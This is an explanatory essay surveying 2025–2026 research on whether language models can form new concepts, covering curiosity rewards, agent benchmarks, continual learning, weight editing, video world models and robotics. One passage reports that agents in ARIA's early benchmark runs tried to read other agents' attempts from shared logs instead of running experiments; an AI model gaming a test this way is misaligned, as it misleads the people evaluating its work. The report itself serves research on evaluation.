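In experiments that began in the 1920s, rats explored mazes without food. When the experimenters later added food, the rats' performance improved abruptly because they had already learned the layout. The psychologist Edward Tolman called this latent learning. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce it in language models.

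In the first stage, a model wrote several answers to each mathematics problem. Xiong and colleagues did not check the answers and set GRPO's advantage to 1 for all of them, so training made those answers more probable, within limits that kept the model close to its starting point. This stage had no intrinsic reward either, so it was not curiosity-driven in the sense of the four formulas. The second stage was ordinary RLVR.

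The first stage alone raised the average mathematics scores of all six models tested. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights gained the most, rising from 9.4% to 22.3% across six tests. Its score on grade-school problems rose from 23.0% to 64.4%.

The advantage over rewarded training was much smaller. Averaged over the six tests, the two-stage models beat those rewarded throughout by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points. Some individual scores fell, including one by 6.7 points for a 3-billion-weight model. Two of the tests had only 30 and 40 problems, so one problem could change a score by 2.5 points or more. Xiong and colleagues list 500 training steps for both kinds of training. If each stage ran for that long, the two-stage models trained for twice as long as the others, which could explain a small advantage.

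The model improved sharply on grade-school problems without any information about which answers were right. Most likely, it could already solve many of the problems and became more consistent at doing so. The paper's mathematical argument for the improvement relies on a similar assumption, that the more useful a token is, the more its probability rises in the sampled model relative to the starting model.

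The comparison with rats is also loose. A rat in a maze learns where the walls are, but the mathematics models were given only the questions and their own unverified answers, so they had no new facts from which to form a concept.

### Surprise about the world

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, make a broader objection to this line of research. Their team includes Schmidhuber. They argue that many methods which researchers call curious only vary the model's output and never test its predictions about the world. CDE's bonus for unlikely answers is one of their examples. They would reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet four requirements, plus a fifth for open-ended research:

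1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly by how much they should improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the context.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

They also propose tests for the first four. To test the second, for example, researchers would show some observations to one agent but not to another, and compare how well the two predict new events. To test the fourth, they would clear an agent's context but keep its permanent memory, and check whether it still predicts well.

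The objection is clearly right about the bonus for unlikely answers, because that bonus depends only on the model's own probabilities. It applies less well to CDE's other bonus. The critic's heads predict the reward that an outside checker will give, and their disagreement shrank during training, as it should if they were learning something. That bonus partly meets the first requirement. However, the reward in these tasks shows only whether an answer is correct, which is very little to learn about a world, and the critic improves over many rounds of training rather than during a single problem.

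Amayuelas and colleagues name three systems that come closer:

- WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment behaves and revises them as it acts.
- SENSEI trains a world model and explores where that model is uncertain.
- AutoDiscovery records a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards a search for the experiments that change the belief most.

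People still define WorldLLM's range of hypotheses and supply AutoDiscovery's datasets, so neither fully meets the fifth requirement. In WorldLLM, a reward for prediction error worked best, and a reward for learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. So a reward that is better in theory may not be better in practice, at least where there is little noise.

They also answer three opposing views. One is that in-context learning already counts, since a model's predictions improve as observations build up in its prompt. They accept that this can meet the first two requirements, but the model doesn't normally choose actions to improve its predictions, and it loses the improvement when the context ends. They cite Elmoznino and colleagues' work as a step toward fixing the first of these problems.

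Amayuelas and colleagues also respond to the view that agents with tools already explore because they run commands and read the results. They argue that this isn't enough unless the agent's predictions improve and it uses them to decide what to try next. They then address a third view, that reinforcement learning does change the weights. They reply that standard training makes those changes between tasks, too late to help the agent choose its next experiment.

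These are reasonable requirements for curiosity, but a system doesn't need to meet them to form a concept. The networks that learned to represent elliptical orbits and gravitational force didn't choose their observations. Meeting the requirements also wouldn't guarantee a new concept, because an agent could choose excellent experiments, remember all the results and use them only to decide between hypotheses it could already express.

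### Whether any trial has produced a new concept

None of these trials has shown that a curiosity reward led a language model to form a new concept. CDE and the latent-learning study report higher scores, and Tuyls and colleagues add that answers became less typical of the base model. A model could achieve both with concepts it already had. The problems also came from areas of mathematics that the models had read about in pretraining, so they are a poor test of whether a model can acquire a concept it lacks.

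That is a reason to doubt strong claims for the existing bonuses, but only weak evidence against curiosity itself. Most of these experiments used language models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and the ones that involved training used models with no more than 8 billion. The models trained on mathematics had no physical or simulated world to investigate. Schmidhuber's argument is about agents that can seek out unfamiliar data, and a model that can only write another solution to a set problem has little opportunity to do so.

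A fairer trial could build on the proposal to remove angular momentum from a model's training text. Researchers would give two copies of such a model the same simulated workshop of wheels, weights and turntables, and let both update their parameters as they worked. They would reward one copy for learning progress, while the other would choose its experiments at random. Both would then have to predict the speed of a comet, which neither had encountered in the workshop. If only the first copy succeeded, and removing one of its internal representations worsened its predictions for both turntables and comets, that would be strong evidence that curiosity had helped it form the concept.

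## Tests of agents in unfamiliar environments

Other studies test finished models in unfamiliar environments, rather than changing their training as curiosity rewards do. The tests measure whether models investigate, detect unexpected results and work out unstated rules. This is closer to a scientist's work than solving set problems is, but the failures are harder to interpret. A model may fail because it lacks a concept, but also because it lost its notes, followed a habit from training, or didn't recognize that something it had learned was relevant.

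### Ignoring the answer

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put a complete solution to each task where an AI agent would probably come across it. They used three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, agents do varied tasks on the command line; in SWE-Bench Verified, they repair real software; and in AppWorld, they manage simulated email, notes and calendars. In the first two, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

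They tested three models, with ten attempts per task. An agent counted as using the solution if any of its commands referred to it, even just to open the file. The ranges cover the three models:

| Benchmark | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | 6% or less |

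The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. In AppWorld, the command's description appeared in 97.5% of the model's attempts, but the model used the command in 0.5% of attempts.

An agent might leave such a file alone because it suspects a trap or considers using the file cheating. To check whether agents were deliberately refusing for reasons like these, Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agents' written reasoning. When agents saw the solution but didn't use it, their reasoning generally didn't mention it. The agents could understand the solutions, since they solved many more tasks when the researchers put the solution in the prompt.

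How often agents used a solution they had seen depended heavily on the setup. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's rate on Terminal-Bench from 11% of attempts to 37%. Adding a file-editing tool on SWE-Bench made agents better at the task but less likely to use the solution. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with only a command line has to look around, while one with an editor starts editing. Telling agents to investigate every file they found increased their use of the solution most, but even with the best settings, they ignored it in most attempts.

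The researchers also tested the effect of training by fine-tuning one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of command-line tasks. The copy trained on AppWorld solved more AppWorld tasks on a single attempt (44% against 35%) but slightly fewer over ten attempts (66% against 69%), and it used the planted solution less often. This resembles the sharpening that other researchers found after reinforcement learning. Engländer and colleagues think the fine-tuning examples are partly to blame, because the environment in them nearly always returns what the expert expected. A model can then learn to fetch information without learning to notice anything else. They tried three ways of training agents to be more curious, such as removing files partway through a task and later restoring them, but none worked.

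Opening a file called solution.sh doesn't require a new concept, so this study is evidence about habits and attention. Such habits could still make it harder to form concepts, since an agent that ignores unexpected observations will miss the ones that a new concept might explain. None of the three models was among the strongest of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to newer systems.

### Choosing what to learn

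The agents in that study had assigned tasks. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals and compared them with 175 people who had played the same game. On each of 144 turns, the player, an apprentice alchemist, picks one of six potions to make, chooses two or four ingredients in order, and finds out whether the recipe was right. A random guess is right one time in 12 for a two-ingredient potion and one time in 24 for a four-ingredient one. Afterward, the player takes a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones, whose recipes the player can infer from the others.

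People got nothing extra for learning the recipes, but most explored widely. They succeeded on 40% of their turns during the game and 64% of the time on the surprise test of the six potions. GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 did better than people during the game but worse on the test, because they tended to find a recipe that worked and keep using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with a nearly perfect score on the six potions. On the two new potions, whose recipes had to be inferred, it scored close to people's average of only 15%.

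Repeating a successful recipe is reasonable for a player who hasn't heard about a test and assumes the aim is to make potions. The study is therefore better evidence about what models choose to pursue than about what they can learn. Gemini's result also makes it hard to blame the general training method, since all these models first learned by predicting text.

Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have held it back. When they told it to think step by step, it did about as well as people on the new potions, and the gap between its game and test scores narrowed, but it chose goals in much the same way as before. Asking models to act like the university students who had played the game made little difference, as did replacing the names of the potions and ingredients with invented words.

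### When a frozen model can guide its own experiments

In the alchemy game, whether a recipe works doesn't depend on what the player did on earlier turns. The masking reward of Elmoznino and colleagues relies on the same condition:

p(result | previous situation, action, rules) = p(result | action, rules)

It holds in many laboratory experiments, where the scientist starts each trial with fresh materials. It usually fails for an agent that moves around, because where the agent ends up depends on where it was. In that case, the expected reward has two extra terms:

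expected reward = information gain + carryover − remainder

The remainder is how much the observation would still reveal about the rules to an agent that already knew all the later events. It shrinks toward zero as the series gets longer, because the later events are eventually enough to determine the rules. The carryover is how much one event helps to predict the next when the agent already knows the rules, and it doesn't shrink. Suppose a robot knows a building perfectly but slips at one junction, going left or right at random and then continuing down that corridor. Seeing which way it slipped makes its next position certain instead of a 50–50 guess. The carryover is therefore 1 bit, although the robot has learned nothing about the building. The robot could keep earning the reward by returning to the junction, which is another version of the noisy TV problem.

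This difficulty does not arise in worlds without randomness. There, an ideal predictor makes errors only because it does not know the rules, so its expected prediction error equals the information gain.

These results also assume that the transformer has been trained on many worlds of the same kind as the new one. It has therefore already learned what sorts of rules are possible and only has to identify the right ones. In an unfamiliar kind of world, an agent would also have to come up with the possible rules.

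### Worlds with invented laws

The experiments in ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) come closer to this situation. ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, created five simulated worlds for its Albert Benchmark. They represent chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, and each has about five rules that differ from those on Earth. ARIA has kept the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data.

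Albert is a program that has a language model act as a small research team. An Explorer takes the first measurements, a Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses which hypothesis to test, and a Technician runs the experiment. Albert repeats the last three steps for up to 24 hours, or until the Director decides the theory is complete. It has three to six simulated instruments and a log of everything it has done. When the log gets too long, a Chronicler condenses it.

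GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found two rules in chemistry and all of them in the causal world. Neither model found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, which included some rules that no tested model found.

The scoring was generous in some ways, although it gave no credit for partly correct rules. ARIA ran each model three times in each world, counted only the best run, and did not penalize wrong rules. An agent with a 30% chance of finding all of a world's rules in a single run would have a 66% chance of a perfect score in that world.

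The benchmark is good evidence that language models can discover rules they haven't read about, but it doesn't show that they form new concepts. A law that is false on Earth can still consist of familiar ideas. For example, "heavier objects fall more slowly" uses only weight and speed. Because the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell how many require more than familiar ideas. ARIA has a related concern that if language models help design such worlds, the rules may be easy for language models to guess.

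In early runs, agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes tried to read other agents' attempts instead of doing experiments. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another. By contrast, the agents that Engländer and colleagues studied ignored solutions that appeared on their screens. The models and software differed, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat a lack of curiosity as a fixed property of language models.

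ARIA also tested whether better tools would help Albert design a material from 40 ingredients when every experiment had a cost. Some versions of Albert could write their own programs or keep general advice from earlier runs. Across 50 runs per version, these additions helped surprisingly little. The programs were sometimes useful, but in other runs Albert spent most of its time debugging them.

### ARC-AGI-3

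ARC-AGI-3 tests similar abilities with 135 turn-based video games that come without instructions, so players have to discover what each control does and what the goal is. The designers left out cultural knowledge that a model could rely on, and at least two people without special training have solved each game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorize them. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that tries everything at random scores low.

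In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and finds three common failures:

- The models saw what an action did without working out how to use it. In one game, Opus learned within six moves that one button turned a container and another applied paint, but never combined them to copy the target picture.
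- They mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules.
- They sometimes won a level without understanding it. Opus completed one first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake.

These look very much like failures to form a concept, especially the last one. A player who understood the first level would have had a rule to use in the second.

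But scores rose quickly. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. It translated games into algebraic notation and worked out its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports a best score of 99.9% for that model. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It described the games as sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them and plan its moves.

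By November, scores had reached 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Smaller models scored much lower, with 5.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### How much of the failure was lost memory

Part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

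OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and replaced the dropped history with a summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the test, but later results support its explanation. ARC Prize now reports two kinds of score. Under its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Under the other, called the provider adapter, a model also keeps its reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, told The Decoder that such settings are fair if they are available to everyone and weren't developed for this benchmark. The standard scores for the last three models in this table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

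| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

GPT-6 Astra's results also show that extra reasoning can partly make up for lost memory. Under the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium effort.

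Memory may also help explain why GPT-5.5 found all five laws of Albert's chemistry world but scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Albert kept a full log and a summary of what it had learned, though the tasks were also very different. But memory can't explain all of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3, because the best score with the standard harness also rose, from under 1% in May to 81.2% by early December. The models themselves must have become much better at this kind of task.

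Those results undermine the claim that a model with fixed weights can't learn unfamiliar rules from experience. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's argument, which was about fields like linear algebra, where ideas build on one another in many layers. An ARC-AGI-3 game probably has only a few layers.

By the working definition, a rule that a model infers on one level of a game and applies to the next is a modest kind of concept, because it groups different situations and supports predictions about new ones. However, it applies only within that game, whereas angular momentum applies to both skaters and comets. A harder test would hide the same unfamiliar rule in two games that look nothing alike and check whether a model that had learned it in one was quicker to use it in the other.

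ARC Prize doesn't regard the results as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed goals and no randomness. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test for an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

### A famous law in disguise

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Panchekha tested ChatGPT Pro on a real law rather than an invented world. He chose Kepler's law that planets move in elliptical orbits, which Kepler worked out from Tycho Brahe's observations. The law is in every large model's training data, but Panchekha hid the clues that would identify it. He simulated 30 years of observations from a planet like Earth, recording the positions of its sun, a planet like Mars and a pole star. He gave the model about 15,000 unlabeled measurements and told it that they came from a "nanocircuit" experiment and had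 an extremely simple, almost geometrical explanation.

The model worked for 67 minutes. It found the cycles in the data, including the roughly two-year cycle of the Mars-like planet, and described the motion with combinations of circles. At one point it had a circle moving around another circle, which amounts to the planets going around the sun, but it never arrived at elliptical orbits. Panchekha called its insight Copernican rather than Keplerian, because Copernicus put the sun at the center but kept circular motion.

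ChatGPT Pro had certainly read about ellipses and Kepler's laws, so its failure doesn't show that training left out those concepts. It may not have recognized where they applied, as when Llama failed to connect its knowledge of zero to an unfamiliar symbol. The disguise also made the problem harder than Kepler's in one respect, because Kepler knew he was looking at the sky. The measurements were angles on a sphere, but the model treated them as positions on a flat surface. Panchekha acknowledges that he may have accidentally made the task too hard, and he describes only one attempt.

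Afterward, he told the model that the answer was a combination of two ellipses, transformed by a sphere, and asked it to check. After another 41 minutes, the model concluded that the data supported his answer better than its own theory, though it still couldn't work out the exact transformation. Models sometimes agree with users too readily, and checking an answer is easier than finding one. But the hint was useful only because the model already understood ellipses. Researchers could give similar hints after failures in other tests to distinguish models that lack a concept from those that have it but don't think to use it.

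## Learning after deployment, and learning from video and action

The models that mastered unfamiliar games in 2026 had fixed weights and relied on good notes. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, finds it strange to build a mind that way. He said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that nobody needed the phrase "continual learning" before the recent excitement about AI, because all learning is continual. He and Javed, his former student, have founded the company Oak Lab. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they want to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain.

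Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating the approximation. For example, a delivery robot might have room to remember only 100 of a city's 10,000 streets. If its memory is fixed, it should store the 100 busiest streets, and it will get lost everywhere else. If it can keep learning, it can instead store the 100 streets it is working in each week.

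More memory would help the robot, but *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why no amount would be enough. It treats the agent as a program running inside the same computer that runs its world, so the agent is smaller than its world whatever its capacity. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that in a fair test of such agents, extra capacity should always help and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning.

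This is a good argument for updating knowledge that varies by place or goes out of date, but a weaker one about concepts. Angular momentum, for example, works the same way everywhere, so a system needs to learn it only once. The robot could also keep current information about the streets in its notes. The hypothesis implies that an agent must keep learning, but not that it must do so by updating its weights.

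### Continual backpropagation

When a network's weights keep changing, new training can overwrite what the network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn anything new.

Sutton's group studied the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024). In one test, a network learns to tell two kinds of picture apart, then two other kinds, and so on through a long series. They found that networks trained by standard methods gradually get worse at learning new tasks, until they learn no better than a shallow network. The same thing happened in reinforcement learning and under many variations of the network and the training algorithm.

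Three changes accompany the decline. The weights grow large, so each step of gradient descent has less effect. Some units "die", meaning they output zero for every input and no longer respond to training. The remaining units increasingly duplicate one another. A new network has none of these problems, because its weights are small, random and varied.

Continual backpropagation keeps supplying a little of that initial randomness. After each ordinary training step, it does the following:

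1. It updates a running average of each unit's utility. In a simple version, utility is the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. It selects a very small fraction of the units with the lowest utility, skipping any that it replaced recently.
3. It gives those units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that they don't disturb the network's output until training finds a use for them.

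For example, a unit with an average output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that total 0.02 has a utility of 0.01. Another unit with the same average output but outgoing weights that total 2 has a utility of 1, so the algorithm would replace the first unit long before the second.

According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier account of the work, the method fully preserved plasticity on the picture tasks and on a series of handwritten-digit tasks. It beat every existing method the group tried on all three test problems and was less sensitive to its settings.

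These results show that a network can lose the ability to learn and that a fix requiring little computation exists. They are weaker evidence about forgetting, because the picture test measures how well a network does its current task, not how much it remembers of earlier ones. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm, and replacing only the units a network barely uses could plausibly protect the ones it relies on. But the tests used small networks on simple tasks, and language models pretrain on a shuffled mixture of subjects rather than one subject after another. A new random unit also isn't a concept, because gradient descent still has to turn it into something useful.

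### Writing a document into the weights

Other researchers keep the language model and look for quick ways to add new material to its weights. One approach, context distillation, uses two copies of the same model. One copy answers questions with a document in its prompt, and the other is trained to give the same answers without the document. This is slow because each new document needs its own round of training.

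Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a separate network to do the job in one step. The team, mostly at the Japanese company Sakana AI, built a network of 309 million weights that reads a document by way of the language model's activations and outputs a small change to the model's weights:

new W = W + αBA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, α is a scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix contains 16 million weights, but if B is 4,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,000, the change takes only 64,000 numbers. Researchers call this compact change a LoRA, for low-rank adaptation.

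The team trained the network on a large collection of documents to minimize

KL(answers with the document in the prompt || answers with the changed weights)

They then tested it on new documents. One test used questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scores below are relative to those of the same model with the text in its prompt:

| Method | Relative score | Time to add a document |
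|---|---|---|
| Context distillation, given the exact test question in advance | 90.1% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7% | 0.2 seconds |
| Context distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 seconds |

On SQuAD, a standard reading test with short passages, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5%. In a simpler experiment, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text. It did so almost perfectly for texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times what it could fit in its prompt. The network had trained only on texts of 256 tokens or fewer.

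The team fed the network activations from a model that could process images, then used the network's output to modify a text-only model. When given ten labels to choose from, such as "church" and "golf ball", the text-only model picked the right one for 75% of photographs.

### Facts or concepts

In the picture experiment, the text-only model already had the concepts of churches and golf balls, so the change to its weights only had to indicate which familiar label applied. The experiment therefore doesn't show the transfer of a new concept. The other tests mostly measured recall and question answering. The training target also limits what Doc-to-LoRA can add, because the changed model is trained to answer as the original would with the document in its prompt. If the original doesn't understand the document, the changed model learns to reproduce that failure.

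The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines representations a model already has, while changing the weights could create new abstractions. It describes two designs from Google researchers that change some of their own weights during use. In Titans, a memory module takes a small gradient step when the input is surprising. Hope extends this idea with a chain of blocks that update at different rates, so that fast blocks learn new material and slow ones retain it.

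The researchers tested part of Hope's design in a version of Llama with 8 billion weights. The model had to learn to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material, from text in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost its ability in Manchu once Kalamang was introduced. With three levels of updating blocks, it kept nearly all of that ability. This takes more than storing facts, because translation depends on rules that apply to new sentences. But Llama had already learned about verbs, plurals and word order from other languages, so it may have needed only to work out how Manchu and Kalamang handle them.

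None of this settles whether changing a model's weights can build concepts that notes in its prompt can't. Byrnes's imagined model with no linear algebra suggests a better test, in which researchers would write a chapter on matrices into the model's weights, then one on eigenvectors, and compare it with an identical model that had both chapters in its prompt. If only the first model could solve hard problems that neither chapter answered, that would be strong evidence that the weight changes had added an ability that the notes could not.

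Cost is another obstacle, because companies serve many people at once with a single set of weights, and this becomes much harder if every user's copy is different. Titans changes only its memory module, but Hope can change almost all of its weights in each session. According to the essay, the first uses will probably be ones where many people share an update, or where a business pays for a model that keeps learning about the business's software and documents.

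### LeCun's case for learning from video

Yann LeCun wants to change the source of the data. In July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to found AMI, a company that builds world models, and reportedly raised $1 billion.

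A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 115 terabytes, nearly twice the 60 terabytes in a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Most of the visual data is repetitive, since one second of a living room looks much like the next, whereas writers tend to leave out what readers already know. The child's advantage therefore lies less in the amount of data than in seeing things that writers seldom describe, such as how a wet cloth folds or how far a cup can tip before it spills.

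Predicting video pixel by pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the missing part instead. Training works like this:

1. The software hides part of a video clip.
2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a set of vectors.
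3. A second network, the predictor, uses those vectors to predict the vectors for the hidden part.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the target vectors.

The loss is the distance between the predicted and target vectors:

loss = | predictor(encoder(visible part)) − copy(hidden part, seen within the full clip) |

The encoder can lower this loss by omitting the leaves and keeping the position of the trunk. It could also produce the same vector for every clip, which would make the predictions perfect without the encoder learning anything. Researchers call this collapse. To guard against it, they commonly apply gradient descent only to the encoder and the predictor, and set the copy's weights to a running average of the encoder's.

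In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. To control a robot arm, it predicted the results of many possible movements and chose the one that would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65–80% of trials. This is good evidence that a network can learn to make useful physical predictions mostly from video, but it doesn't show that a language model couldn't learn the same things.

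### Language models that control robots

If language models lacked basic physical concepts, we would expect them to be bad at controlling robots, and for a while they were. Researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, though they could complete real tasks by supervising a pretrained controller. Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint a copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the fifth version was very good.

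The robotics company XDOF gave such models 16 tasks on real two-armed robots and repeated each 30 times. Some tasks require physical reasoning, such as pulling a towel to bring a distant toy within reach. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) ("GPT-6.2 Astra deals embodied models another blow") reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials and its successor, two months later, in 41.2%. The successor tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

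Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. For each task, a model practiced five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, doing a sum on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. Its weights didn't change between practice and test, so anything it carried over from practice had to be in its notes and code.

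But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no robot finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many tests, ranks language models first and second among all robot controllers, ahead of any system designed specifically for robots. It also notes that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. But progress is fast. On five long-running tests, the best controller succeeded in at least four attempts out of five on a quarter of the tasks in August 2026, and on 43% of them by November.

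This is strong evidence against the view that only a completely different approach can handle the physical world. It is weaker evidence that text is enough, because these models work from camera images and their developers must have trained them on pictures as well as words. LeCun could also point out that loading laundry depends on the kind of knowledge that writers leave out. But a robot may be clumsy because its commands arrive too slowly, even if its model has learned how cloth behaves. *Robot-Use Agents* explains that language models are slow to issue each command, so a plate can slip before the robot responds.

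### Looking for links in the background

*LLM Daydreaming*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, starts from a different gap. People go on thinking when they have no task, and a useful idea sometimes arrives in the shower. Language models compute only when somebody asks them something. Gwern proposes a background process with four steps:

1. Pick two stored ideas at random.
2. Ask a model to look for a link between them that isn't obvious.
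3. Ask a second model to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Save the best results to memory, where they can become part of later pairs.

The last step means the process never has to search directly for combinations of three or more ideas. If it combines position and momentum into angular momentum, the system can store the result in its database as one idea and later pair it with another, much as people chunk ideas in their minds.

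Daydreaming is expensive because almost every pair of ideas is useless. A store of 10,000 ideas contains about 50 million pairs, and each new idea adds 10,000 more. Gwern guesses, from the human example, that daydreaming could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run. He thinks few ordinary users would pay that much for an occasional insight, but AI companies might pay it to create training data for cheaper models.

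The critic's task in step 3 is the hardest. Suppose that 50 of the 50 million pairs are valuable and that the critic wrongly accepts one useless pair in 10,000. It would then save about 5,000 bad ideas along with the 50 good ones, and the bad ones would go into later combinations. Gwern warns that the search may find ideas that the critic rates highly but that aren't valuable. His proposal fits the view that most invention is recombination, but if some concepts can't be built from stored ones, pairing won't find them.

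Gwern wrote the essay to explain why language models had never made a major discovery, a premise that is now out of date because of the theorems models proved in 2026. His daydreaming mechanism may still be worth trying, because it would search for its own questions, while the models that proved those theorems already had a question to work on.

### Would a missing method cause much delay?

If one of these critics is right and AGI does need a new method, it is tempting to conclude that AGI is far away. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts the premise for the sake of argument and rejects the conclusion. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In its usual form, if A years have passed since the last big advance, the chance of another within t years is

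t / (t + A)

Researchers introduced the transformer nine years ago. The formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since 3 / (3 + 9) is a quarter. It gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, within about five years. People who expect language models alone to become AGI often give similar dates.

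Transformers took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but Alexander attributes most of that time to building bigger models. The hardware now exists, so a laboratory could test a new method at full size much sooner. A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement* estimates that the computation in a human lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, costs about $200,000 now and will cost about $30,000 in five years. The reader adds that a new method could build on language models even if they aren't enough by themselves.

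The formula is the weak part of the argument because it estimates when some advance of a given size will arrive, not when the particular advance AGI needs will arrive. AGI might need two or three such advances. Critics also doubt that so much existing work would carry over, since engineers have spent years adapting chips, software and training recipes to transformers, and a system that learns continuously might need very different ones. Others answer that even 15 years would be enough to redo that work, because all of modern deep learning took about that long to develop.

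Alexander also argues that the leading laboratories won't risk a new method while scaling still works. That could delay the search for one, but Sutton and LeCun already run companies devoted to it. If either succeeds, the remaining delay will depend on how well the new method runs on hardware built for the old one.

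## Discoveries made by deployed systems

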